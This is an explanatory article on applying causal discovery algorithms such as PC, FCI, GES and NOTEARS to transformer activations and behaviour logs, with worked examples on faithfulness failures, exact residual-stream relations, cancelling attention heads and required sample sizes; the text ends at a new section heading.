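# Causal discovery on language model activations and behaviour logs

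## What causal discovery does, and what data a language model gives it

Causal discovery uses algorithms to infer from data which variables cause which, usually without experiments. The input is a table in which each row is a case and each column a variable. The output is a graph whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed the methods since about 1990, mostly for fields such as genetics, epidemiology and neuroscience, where experiments are often too slow, too expensive or impossible.

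The record in those fields is mixed. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes a search for genes that influence when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers, using expression levels of 21,326 genes in only 47 samples. Of the 25 genes that the method ranked highest, five were already known to influence flowering time. Biologists could test nine of the others in viable mutant plants, and four of those nine also influenced it. However, most reanalyses of a famous set of protein measurements did not recover the graph that experts accept.

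A large language model is an unusual subject for these algorithms. Anyone with the model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, on as many inputs as they like. People who can only send it prompts can still log its answers. The question is whether an algorithm can infer the model's mechanism from these records.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since the weights and functions account for everything it does. But researchers lack a shorter description, in variables that a person can understand. Causal discovery might find one. Collecting the data takes little compute, because a single run of the model yields all its activations, whereas an experiment needs a new run for every activation it changes. The results are also unusually easy to check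 because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest parts exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

### Causal graphs, and seeing against doing

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles, or DAG (directed acyclic graph). An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the variables in the graph. Take three activations from successive layers of a model, and suppose that these equations generate them:

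- A = noise (layer 1)
- B = 0.8A + noise (layer 2)
- C = 0.5B + noise (layer 3)

The three noise terms are independent of each other, have mean 0 and variance 1, and represent everything else that makes the values vary between inputs. The graph is A → B → C.

If a researcher only records the values, which is called seeing, A is on average about 0.28 units higher on inputs where C is one unit higher. (This slope is the covariance of A and C, 0.4, divided by the variance of C, 1.41.) Doing, or intervention, means setting a variable from outside and letting the rest of the system run. If the researcher overwrites C with a value one unit higher, A does not change, because no causal path runs from C to A. If the researcher instead overwrites A with a value one unit higher, C rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

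An arrow is therefore a claim about what would happen in an experiment. According to Glymour and colleagues, X → Y means that if everything else in the graph stays fixed, X and Y vary together when someone forces X to vary, but not when someone forces Y to vary. Causal discovery tries to infer such arrows from observational data alone.

Conditional independence connects a causal graph to data. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases where the third has the same value, one carries no information about the other. A rule called d-separation gives the independences that a graph implies. Two variables are independent, given the variables we condition on, if every path between them is blocked, whichever way the arrows point. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless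 we condition on the middle variable or on anything downstream of it.

Khamseh's Edinburgh lecture course, *Methods for Causal Inference*, illustrates colliders with a car that needs both fuel and a charged battery to start. Knowing whether the tank is full doesn't help a driver predict whether the battery is charged. But once the driver knows that the car won't start, finding that the tank is full makes a flat battery much more likely.

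### The three assumptions

Getting from independences in a table back to a graph takes assumptions, and most of the classical algorithms share three.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, each variable is, given its direct causes, independent of everything it does not affect. In the example, A carries no further information about C once B is known. Every d-separation in the graph therefore implies a corresponding independence in the data.

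*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure and none from effects that cancel or from exact functional dependence. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Graphical Causal Models* gives the usual defence, that a violation requires an "elaborate conspiracy" among the distributions, and almost any change to one of them would destroy it. This defence is weaker for a network that computes many of its values as exact functions of others.

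*Causal sufficiency* means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. This condition is hard to meet when the table contains only a few dozen of a model's many thousands of activations.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, list a fourth assumption, that the statistical tests give the right answers. They consider it arguably the most fragile in practice, since no test on a finite sample is always right.

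### PC on three activations

PC, the oldest causal discovery algorithm in wide use, is named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. It is a constraint-based method, which means it removes and orients edges by testing conditional independence. It runs as follows on the three activations above.

1. Join every pair with an undirected edge: A–B, B–C and A–C.
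2. Test each pair for plain independence. The covariances are 0.8 for A and B, 0.82 for B and C, and 0.4 for A and C. None is zero, so every edge stays.
3. Test each pair again given one neighbour. The partial covariance of A and C given B is their covariance minus the part that runs through B: 0.4 − (0.8 × 0.82)/1.64 = 0, where 1.64 is the variance of B. The edge A–C goes, and PC stores B as the variable that separated them. The other two partial covariances are 0.57 (A and B given C) and 0.5 (B and C given A), so those edges stay.
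4. Continue with larger conditioning sets while there are enough neighbours to fill them. Here there are not, and the undirected graph A–B–C remains.
5. Look for colliders. In each triple whose ends are not adjacent, check whether the middle variable was in the set that separated the ends. If not, the triple is a collider. B did separate A from C, so this one is not.

These are exact population values. On real data, PC has to test whether a correlation is zero. The default test for continuous variables is Fisher's z, which transforms the partial correlation into a number that behaves like a standard normal variable when the true value is zero. With 1,000 recorded inputs, the plain correlation of A and C (0.34) gives a z of about 11, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The partial correlation given B would exceed the cut-off by chance in about one sample in 20, and PC would then keep a false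 edge. If the test misses a real dependence, PC deletes a true edge. Either error can also lead to wrong arrows. Averin and colleagues warn that a partial correlation of zero amounts to independence only under restrictive conditions, usually joint normality.

PC has found the edges but not their directions. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C fit the independences equally well, because each implies only that A and C are independent given B. Such a set of graphs is an equivalence class, and more data of the same kind can't narrow it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses the same structure to show that intervening on A changes C in the first graph but has no effect on C in the other two.

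For activations, the order of the layers can show which graph is right, and a geneticist rarely has such an ordering. Layer 2 runs after layer 1, so B cannot cause A, and C cannot cause B. That rules out two of the three graphs and leaves A → B → C. PC accepts such background knowledge as a list of forbidden or required edges.

By Khamseh's count, the number of possible graphs on n variables lies between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 3^(n(n−1)/2). For ten variables, that is between about 3.5 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10²¹. A complete order of the variables reduces the number to the lower figure, because each pair then has either a forward arrow or none. The order determines which way any arrow points, but working out whether there is an arrow still depends on the three assumptions.

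Sometimes PC can orient arrows from the data alone. For example, let D be a second layer-1 activation, independent of A, and let B = 0.8A + 0.8D + noise. PC removes the edge A–D in its first round of tests, without conditioning on anything. A and D are now both adjacent to B but not to each other, and PC separated them without conditioning on B, so it draws A → B ← D. (Conditioning on an effect makes its causes dependent, as in the car example. Here, the partial covariance of A and D given B is −0.28.) PC can then orient the edge B–C. An arrow from C to B would make B a collider between A and C as well, but conditioning on B separates A from C, so the arrow must be B → C. Glymour and colleagues use a graph of the same shape to show that PC can recover the whole structure from independences.

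PC is fast when the true graph is sparse. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has, so PC is impractical for dense graphs. The original version's result also depends on the order of the columns in the table. A later variant, PC-stable, removes that dependence from the search for edges.

### FCI and hidden common causes

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops the causal sufficiency assumption and keeps the others. It begins like PC, then runs extra tests with larger conditioning sets, because conditioning only on neighbours can fail to remove a spurious edge when there are hidden variables.

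An example from Glymour and colleagues has four measured variables, X, Y, Z and W, and one hidden variable, U. X causes Y, W causes Z, and U causes both Y and Z. In the data, X is independent of Z and W, and Y is independent of W, so the edges X–Y, Y–Z and Z–W remain. X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, so Y is a collider and the edge Y–Z has an arrowhead at Y. By the same reasoning, Z is a collider, so the edge also has an arrowhead at Z. PC has to give the edge one direction, so these two results conflict. FCI writes Y ↔ Z, which means that neither variable causes the other and that some unmeasured variable affects both.

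The output is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Each end of an edge has one of three marks:

- an arrowhead at Y means that Y is not a cause of the variable at the other end;
- a tail means that it is a cause, directly or through other variables;
- a circle means that the independences leave the matter open.

In the example, the edge from X to Y has a circle at X and an arrowhead at Y. These marks mean that X may cause Y, the two may share a hidden cause, or both. No method that relies only on independences can determine which.

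FCI can also rule out hidden causes. In the four-activation example, B and C cannot have a hidden common cause, because A and C would then be dependent given B. In the worst case, the computation FCI needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Its output is also easy to read too much into. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, warn users that a PAG represents a whole class of models that may contain hidden causes, not one fully observed model.

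### Searching by score

Score-based methods have the same target. They score each graph on how well it fits the data, subtract a penalty for complexity, and search for the highest total. The preference for simpler graphs links these methods to independence tests, because under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, the correct equivalence class consists of the graphs with the fewest edges that can still produce the data (*An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, 2025).

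**Greedy Equivalence Search (GES)** starts from a graph with no edges. It repeatedly makes the edge insertion that most improves a score, until none improves it, and then removes edges in the same way. Each step moves from one equivalence class of graphs to another. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood of the data minus (log n)/2 for each parameter, where n is the number of rows.

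With 1,000 rows from the first example (without D), joining A and B raises the log-likelihood by about 247 for a penalty of 3.5, so GES adds that edge first. Joining B and C raises the log-likelihood by about 172. Once both edges are in, joining A and C should raise it by almost nothing for the same penalty, so GES stops at A–B–C, the class that PC found.

With unlimited data and a suitable score, GES provably reaches the right class, but on finite data it can stop before finding the best-scoring graph. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, ran it on simulated tables, most of them with 10,000 rows and 25 or 50 variables. It returned more edges than the true graph had, especially when that graph was dense. The true graph still had the better score, so the errors came from the search rather than the scoring. Their variant, which deletes edges as early as it can,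 did better.

**NOTEARS.** GES moves one edge at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, instead turned the search into continuous optimisation, the kind of problem that gradient methods solve. Let W be a matrix of edge weights for d variables. NOTEARS minimises the squared error of predicting each variable from its parents, plus a penalty on the sizes of the weights that favours sparse graphs. The difficulty is to keep out cycles, and for that they use a smooth function that is zero exactly when W has none:

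h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here W∘W squares each entry of W, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The matrix exponential, exp, is a sum of scaled powers of the matrix, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal. The diagonal of the k-th power adds up the weighted routes that return to their starting point in k steps. A graph without cycles has no such routes, so the trace is just the d contributed by the identity matrix, and the formula subtracts d to give zero.

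For A → B → C with weights 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0. Adding an arrow from C back to A with weight 1 raises h to about 0.08. The algorithm increases the penalty on h until h is practically zero, then deletes all weights below a threshold. Because the problem is not convex, the method is not guaranteed to find the best graph.

**DAGMA.** Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, replace the exponential with a log-determinant:

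h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

I is the identity matrix and s is a positive number larger than the spectral radius of W∘W (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues). This restriction is needed because outside that range some graphs with cycles also give zero. For the same three-variable cycle, with s = 1, the penalty is about 0.17, twice that of NOTEARS, because the exponential divides the contribution of a k-step route by k factorial, while the log-determinant divides it only by k. The penalty therefore shrinks more slowly as cycles get longer. Bello and colleagues also report better-behaved gradients and about a tenfold speedup.

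Both methods return a single graph with every arrow oriented, whereas PC and GES return a class of equivalent graphs. In the running example, the extra information comes from the units in which the variables are measured. For each of the three equivalent graphs, the table gives the sum of the prediction-error variances, which the squared-error part of NOTEARS minimises.

| Graph | Effect on C of setting A one unit higher | Error, original units | Error, every variable rescaled to variance 1 |
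|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| A ← B ← C | 0 | 3.18 | 2.32 |
| A ← B → C | 0 | 3.25 | 2.32 |

In the original units, the true graph scores best because all the noise terms have the same variance. After rescaling, the three graphs score equally. Ni points out that equal noise variances identify the direction in a linear model, but rescaling a variable makes the variances unequal without changing any cause. Standardising the data is therefore a modelling choice that can affect the inferred graph. There is no particular reason to expect equal noise in activations from different layers, so an arrow inferred from scale alone deserves little trust.

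The shape of the noise can also indicate causal direction. LiNGAM, a method for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, uses the fact that regressing an effect on its cause leaves an error independent of the cause, while the reverse regression leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the effect but still depends on it. With Gaussian noise, the error is independent of the predictor in both regressions, so they can't be used to tell cause from effect.

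Most studies compare a learned graph with a known one using *structural Hamming distance*, the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn one graph into the other. If the true graph is A → B → C, a graph with an extra arrow from A to C has distance 1, and the fully reversed chain has distance 2, although no independence test could distinguish it from the true graph. Nazaret and Blei avoid this problem by measuring the distance between equivalence classes, which is 0 for the reversed chain. A low distance can also mislead, because a method that returns no edges has a distance equal to the number of true edges, which is small when the true graph is sparse.

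### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token position a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer adds to. Within a layer, attention heads add information from other positions, in most language models only earlier ones. A small feedforward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. One run of this procedure is called a forward pass.

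Every layer adds to the same stream, so a head in layer 1 can affect layer 3 directly, without going through any component of layer 2. Arrows can therefore skip layers, so the missing edge A–C in the example would be a real finding about a model.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, treats this whole computation as a causal graph that is complete but far too large to understand. Researchers therefore have to pick coarser or more meaningful variables, such as the output of a layer, a head, an MLP, or a single neuron (one entry of an activation vector). Concepts that people can name often do not correspond to single neurons, which has made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular. An SAE is a separate network trained afterwards on recorded activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a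 few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it is active on one recognisable thing, such as French text.

SAE features are zero on most inputs, so their distribution is far from the normal distribution that Fisher's z assumes. Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational because training one involves no intervention, so it doesn't establish whether a feature has any effect on the model's output.

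Answering this question requires an intervention, and two kinds are common. Ablation removes a value, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the same component's value on another input. The researcher then compares some measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer, with and without the change. Mueller and colleagues call the difference the component's indirect effect. Both interventions are "doing" in the sense used above, carried out on the actual system, so their results can be used to check what causal discovery infers from activations.

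### Two kinds of table, and two things a graph may describe

Researchers can feed a discovery algorithm two kinds of data from a language model. In an *activation table*, each row is a prompt or a token position, and each column is an activation, meaning the output of a head, a neuron or an SAE feature. The layers give the columns an order, and only computing time limits the number of rows.

In a *behaviour table*, each row is a prompt or a whole conversation. Some columns are prompt features, which are labelled properties of the input such as its length, its language or the opinion the user states. Other columns record what the model did, such as whether it refused, answered correctly or agreed with the user. Building the table requires no access to the model's internals. Its columns are also less fully ordered than activations are, because the prompt comes before the answer but the prompt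 features have no order among themselves comparable to the order of layers.

With either table, a learned arrow may reflect the model's computation or only regularities in the text it reads. Suppose that one SAE feature in layer 4 is active on French text and another in layer 9 is active on prices in euros. French documents mention euros more often than most, so the two features are correlated. If no other column in the table accounts for the correlation, PC keeps an edge between them, and the layer order directs it from French to euros. But the model may compute the euro feature from the euro sign alone, in which case the arrow reflects only a pattern in the documents. Ablating the French feature while keeping the text the same would test this. If the euro feature does not change, the model does not use the French feature to compute it.

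The same thing happens with behaviour logs. Users who state an opinion may also write longer prompts, and an edge between opinion and length would then describe the users rather than the model. The model's processing does lie between a stated opinion and the model's agreement, but an edge from one to the other could still come from something else that opinionated prompts have in common, such as their topic. A researcher can test this by rewriting each prompt so that only the opinion changes, and running the model again.

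## Theory: exact dependence and cancelling effects

Faithfulness rules out exact functional dependence and effects that cancel. The way a transformer works gives reasons to expect both.

### A forward pass adds no noise

In the example with three activations, every equation had its own noise term. A real forward pass has no such terms, because the same prompt and weights produce the same activations each time, apart from rounding. Randomness usually enters only afterwards, when software samples the next token from the model's probabilities. All the variation in an activation table therefore comes from the inputs, and whatever looks like noise in one column is the effect of activations that the table leaves out.

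Exact functions mislead PC. Suppose a layer computes X′ = 2X + 1 from an earlier activation X, and a third activation reads X′, so that Y = 0.5X′ + noise. (The noise stands for omitted activations.) The true graph is X → X′ → Y. Every pair is correlated, so all three edges survive PC's first round. In the second round PC conditions on one variable at a time:

- Given X′, the value of X is fixed. A constant carries no information about anything, so X and Y are independent and PC deletes X–Y, correctly.
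- Given X, the value of X′ is fixed. X′ and Y are then independent too, and PC deletes X′–Y, which is a mistake.

PC keeps only the edge X–X′ and isolates Y, although Y correlates with both. The same happens when X′ is any invertible function of X, whether the direct cause of Y is X or X′. If X determines X′ but not the reverse (for example, if X′ is the sign of X), PC still isolates Y when its direct cause is X′, as *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows. When the direct cause is X, PC keeps the edge X–Y, because X still varies when X′ is held constant.

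Such pairs are easy to record by accident. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so if layer 5 adds nothing along some direction, the values along that direction are the same before and after layer 5. A table with a column for each of these values contains an X and an X′.

The stream is also an exact sum. Take one entry of the stream before an MLP (R), the MLP's contribution to it (M), and the same entry afterwards (R′ = R + M). Any two of these determine the third. Casini and Baumgartner (2023), in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, give the example of an amplifier whose total gain is the sum of its two transistors' gains. Each of the three gains is constant given the other two, so even with perfect information about independences, PC cuts every edge between the gains and the amplifier's input or the loudspeaker's distortion. In an activation table, R, M and R′ would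 likewise lose their edges to earlier and later layers.

A graph in which Y is isolated cannot produce a correlation between Y and X, so a column that correlates with others but ends up without edges is a warning sign of this error. The error arises mainly when one, two or three other columns determine a column exactly. A head's output is an exact function of thousands of earlier activations, but PC does not condition on that many variables at once.

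### What PC returns on real samples

With a finite table, the errors can go either way. Fisher's z relies on the partial correlation, which for X and Y given Z is

(ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_ZY) / (√(1 − ρ_XZ²) √(1 − ρ_ZY²))

If Z is an exact linear function of X with a positive slope, ρ_XZ is 1 and ρ_XY equals ρ_ZY. The formula then gives 0/0, so the software's result depends on rounding error.

Casini and Baumgartner simulated 2,000 data sets of 10,000 rows each from a linear system built around the amplifier. When G was the exact sum of A and B, an average of 25.0% of the edges PC returned were false, compared with 8.2% when G had its own noise. Independences due to the exact sum appeared as strong correlations. A test that does not use partial correlations detected these independences better, but PC's results did not improve overall. With that test, 26.8% of the edges were false, and PC found only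 51.1% of the true ones, compared with 81.8% using Fisher's z, which relies on partial correlations.

PC made the opposite error on census data. In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) used 3,000 records with five variables, including annual income and the same income multiplied by a constant. PC with Fisher's z connected the two income columns only to each other, as in the X and X′ example. So when a table contains exact relations, both the edges PC finds and the ones it omits are unreliable.

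### Methods that allow for exact relations

In 2007 Clark Glymour proposed a variant of PC for deterministic systems. As Casini and Baumgartner describe it, the variant ignores an independence if the conditioning variables completely fix one of the two variables being tested. If it has no other reason to delete the edge between them, it keeps the edge and marks it with a question mark. They object that in the amplifier the variant still wrongly deletes the edges from A and B to the distortion, because the total gain carries all the information about A and B that matters for the distortion.

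That objection is weaker for a transformer, because later layers take the sum as input. R and M act on those layers only through R′, so deleting the direct edges is correct. But with a complete record, the method would leave almost every edge in doubt. If R′ determines a later activation Y, the method also ignores the independence of Y and M given R′, so the M–Y edge keeps its question mark.

Li and colleagues replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption, the *sparsest Markov representation*: among all equivalence classes that satisfy the Markov condition, the true one has the fewest edges, and no other class ties with it. Under this assumption and some mild conditions, an exact search, which guarantees the best-scoring graph, finds the right class in the limit of unlimited data. Exact search is slow, so their method, DGES, confines it to where it is needed:

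1. Find the smallest sets of variables in which some fix another.
2. Run a modified GES on the whole table, ignoring any independence that an exact relation produces.
3. Run exact search on those sets and their neighbours.

They also had to change the score, because BIC takes the logarithm of the residual variance, which is zero for an exact relation. In simulations, exact search and DGES generally recovered the edges between deterministic and other variables better than GES or Glymour's variant did.

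The guarantee covers edges among noisy variables, and between noisy variables and a deterministic set, but not edges inside the set. It also requires that a noisy variable have fewer direct causes in a minimal deterministic set than the size of that set minus one. For a pair such as X and X′, that means none, so the guarantee excludes the opening example, where Y has one. X → X′ → Y and X′ ← X → Y both have two edges and fit the data equally well. Both also respect layer order, so a researcher has to overwrite X′ alone and see whether Y changes to tell them apart.

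*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a unique causal structure in linear models, even with hidden common causes. A transformer's residual additions are linear, but the transformer as a whole is not.

Another option is to treat a whole activation vector as one variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that exact relations inside a vector need not violate faithfulness among the vectors. Grouping neurons this way removes redundancy within a layer but not between layers. An MLP's output at a token position is a function of the stream vector at that position, so the vector before the MLP fully determines the vector after it.

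Partial determinism, where the relation holds in only one direction, may do less harm. For example, bronze always contains copper, but copper also occurs elsewhere. Glymour and Ramsey consider such relations in *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, a reply to Casini and Baumgartner. They concede that PC misses the connection between B and C if A determines B and B causes C. But in their simulation of one-way relations, with four present-or-absent variables and 1,000 cases, PC recovered the whole graph. They tried essentially one set of probabilities, so the result shows only that PC can succeed in such cases. SAE features could be related in the same way, for example if a feature for French verbs is active only when a feature for French text is.

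### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness can also fail when every variable has noise. Let A, B and Y be activations in successive layers, with independent noise terms of variance 1:

- A = noise
- B = 0.8A + noise
- Y = 0.6A − 0.75B + noise

A raises Y directly by 0.6 per unit and lowers it through B by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The total effect and the covariance of A and Y are therefore both zero, so PC deletes A–Y in its first round. It keeps the edges A–B and B–Y. Because PC did not condition on B to separate A from Y, it treats B as a collider and returns A → B ← Y. This graph omits the true arrow A → Y and reverses B → Y.

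The mistake can't be detected from the data, because a system with the graph A → B ← Y could produce exactly the same joint distribution. That graph has one fewer arrow than the true one, so the sparsest-graph assumption also selects the wrong answer. But in the true system, changing A while holding B fixed shifts Y by 0.6 per unit of A.

Layer order rules out Y → B, but forbidding this arrow in PC does not restore A–Y, because PC deleted that edge before it considered directions. Changing the test to condition on B would keep the edge, since the partial correlation of A and Y given B is 0.42, which would give a z of about 14 with 1,000 prompts. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out that, for three variables in a known order, testing each possible arrow given the other earlier variables is enough and avoids the faithfulness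 problem.

Some attention heads have this arrangement of effects. In 2023 researchers described heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that lower the score of a word from the prompt when earlier layers already favour repeating it. In the example, A would be the output of an earlier head that raises the word's score, B the suppressing head's activity, and Y the word's score. The cancellation is complete only if the suppressing head removes exactly as much as the earlier head adds. If it removes less, a weaker correlation remains.

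### Backup heads

Backup heads can look similar in an experiment but work differently. The best-known example comes from a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Heads called name movers copy the name to the output. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers and reported that other heads became active only then. The same year, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer can make later layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, and it is also known as self-repair.

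Suppose a primary head adds 1 to the right name's score, and a backup head adds 0.7 only if the primary is missing. Ablating the primary lowers the score by only 0.3, which understates its effect in ordinary runs. Observational data avoid this problem because the primary's activity varies with the score. But the backup's activity is always zero in those data, so no algorithm can connect it to any other variable.

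| | Suppressing head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in ordinary runs | Opposes the earlier head | None, in the ideal case |
| Correlation between earlier head and output | Weak or zero | Strong |
| Ablating the earlier head, rest of the model free to respond | Little change | Little change |
| Ablating it with the later head held at its ordinary value | Large change | Large change |

Suppression therefore hides an arrow from simple observation, and a plain ablation can miss it too. When there is a backup, only the ablation is misleading. An experiment can disagree with a learned graph without refuting it, because the experiment's result depends on what the researcher held fixed.

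Real heads fit this pattern less neatly. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the primary name movers and the backup heads in GPT-2 separately, and found an effect of only 0.14 for the primaries and 0.74 for the backups. When they also held sampled sets of downstream components at their ordinary values, as part of a circuit-discovery method that allows for interactions, the primaries had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. The 0.74 also suggests that the backups contribute something in ordinary runs, because patching a head that contributed nothing on either prompt would have had no effect.

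### Near-violations and the number of prompts

In a finite sample, a correlation close to zero causes the same trouble as exact cancellation, as *When Dependence Disappears* stresses. Theorists therefore use a stricter condition. A distribution is *λ-strong-faithful* if every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value.

Uhler and colleagues measured how often this condition fails. They generated random linear graphs with noise of equal variance and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the graphs violated the condition for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. More data makes smaller correlations detectable, but the gain is slow. At the 1% level with 80% power, detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 117,000 independent rows,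 and detecting 0.001 takes 11.7 million.

The failure rate rises with the number of variables and the density of the graph. For a tree, in which only one path joins any two variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of failures is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), where p is the number of variables. With 64 variables and λ = 0.03, that is 85%. Excluding small weights greatly reduces failures in trees, which have no parallel paths that could cancel, but makes hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths. A transformer is more like the latter, because each component can act on every later layer both directly and through the layers in between. However, trained weights are not uniform random draws, so these percentages do not estimate the failure rate for a language model.

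Near-copies in the residual stream are a likely source of weak partial correlations. Let X have variance 1, let X′ equal X plus a small contribution with standard deviation 0.06, and let Y = 0.5X′ + noise with variance 1. The correlation between X′ and Y is 0.45, but their partial correlation given X is only 0.03. With 1,000 prompts and a 5% significance level, PC would detect this partial correlation in only about one sample in six. In most of the other samples, it would remove the edges from Y to both X and X′, as it would if X′ were an exact copy of X.

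The number of prompts needed follows from Fisher's z. The transformed value of a partial correlation r is atanh(r), with a standard error of 1/√(n − k − 3) for n prompts and k conditioning variables. A two-sided test at the 1% level has a cut-off of 2.576 standard errors, and 80% power requires another 0.842. For r = 0.03 and k = 2:

n = ((2.576 + 0.842) / 0.0300)² + 5 ≈ 13,000

These must be separate prompts, since tokens from the same text are not independent rows.

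PC also runs many tests. With 64 variables there are 2,016 pairs, and each pair has 1,891 possible sets of two conditioning variables from the other 62, which makes about 3.8 million possible tests. If all the variables were independent, about 38,000 of these tests would give a false alarm at the 1% level. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the cut-off has to rise to about 5.95 standard errors and the sample has to grow to about 51,000 prompts. In practice PC runs fewer tests, because it deletes many edges early.

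Missed dependences are the more serious danger for a true edge, because PC deletes an edge the first time a test fails to detect dependence. If PC ran ten independent tests on a true edge, each with 80% power, it would keep the edge only 11% of the time. PC's tests share the same data, so they are not independent and the real figure will differ. Recording activations on 51,000 prompts is feasible, but building a behaviour table of that size is much harder if people have to label the prompt features by hand.

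### Does training make cancellation likely?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has measure zero. If effect strengths are drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability that an effect of 0.6 is cancelled by one of exactly −0.6 is zero. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that something with measure zero need not be rare. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them constantly, because nobody picks numbers at random from the number line.

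Andersen argues that evolutionary selection is also not random. Sea slugs in estuaries survive large swings in salinity because several mechanisms, including two ion pumps in their muscle cells, keep their internal salinity steady. External salinity acts on the cells in several ways, but over the natural range it is statistically independent of internal salinity. Slugs with poorly balanced mechanisms died, so balanced mechanisms are far more common than chance would predict. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) agrees that such failures of faithfulness should be widespread, but distinguishes them from cancelling paths and denies that they are a problem for causal inference.

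Training also selects weights for their results, which can produce an exact zero. Suppose A and B are as before, but Y = 0.6A + bB + noise. Suppose also that the right output does not depend on A, so any variation A causes in Y is error, and that training adjusts only b to minimise the squared error. The best value is b = −0.48/1.64, or about −0.29, which makes the covariance of B and Y equal to 0.48 + 1.64b = 0. B acts on Y, but the two are uncorrelated, so PC deletes the edge between them. The covariance is exactly zero because least squares always leaves the error uncorrelated with every input whose weight it fits. If B carried A's signal without noise, the best weight would be −0.75, and the effect of A on Y would cancel completely.

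So the measure-zero argument does not carry over to trained weights without further support. But the calculation is far from a real model. Language models mostly train on a different loss, each weight is used in many contexts, and training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Any balance also holds on average over the training text and may not hold on a researcher's prompts. Researchers can therefore check for cancellation by learning the graph again on a different mix of prompts. An edge that appears only in the new mix may have been hidden by cancellation, although patterns in the text can also make edges appear or disappear.

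Deliberate correction may be a stronger reason to expect cancellation in behaviour tables. In another paper, Weinberger reports Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover's argument that faithfulness is likely to fail where a policymaker wants two paths to cancel. A developer who trains a model not to be swayed by users' opinions is in a similar position. Training might remove the opinion's influence, or it might add a second influence that offsets it on typical prompts. Either way, a log would show no association between opinion and answer.

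### Weaker assumptions and coarser variables

Some algorithms need less than full faithfulness. A cautious version of PC can rely on *adjacency faithfulness* alone, which requires only that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever one conditions on. This version leaves more edges undirected, and it does not help in the cancellation example, where A and Y are adjacent but independent.

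The sparsest-graph assumption fails on that triangle too, but it works on some longer loops. If A → B → C → D → E and a direct arrow A → E cancels the chain's effect, PC deletes A–E. The true graph has five edges, and barring further coincidences, any graph outside its equivalence class needs at least six to satisfy the Markov condition, so an exact search recovers the arrow. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) extends such searches to hundreds of variables in the linear Gaussian case. It limits the search using the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist if one column of the table is an exact linear sum of others.

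Layer order is the best protection against cancellation if the tests condition on all the other earlier variables. It does not protect against exact copies, because these tests then give 0/0 again, so the researcher has to drop columns or choose coarser ones.

Describing a deterministic model with coarser variables reintroduces noise. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes an image classifier's output using features that a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, rather than pixels. The classifier is deterministic, but the named features do not fully determine its output, so the causal model has an error term. Sani and colleagues also assume that no named feature fully determines another. The details that a coarse description omits can influence several of its variables at once, which violates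 causal sufficiency, so Sani and colleagues use FCI instead of PC.

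## Theory: hidden common causes and the choice of variables

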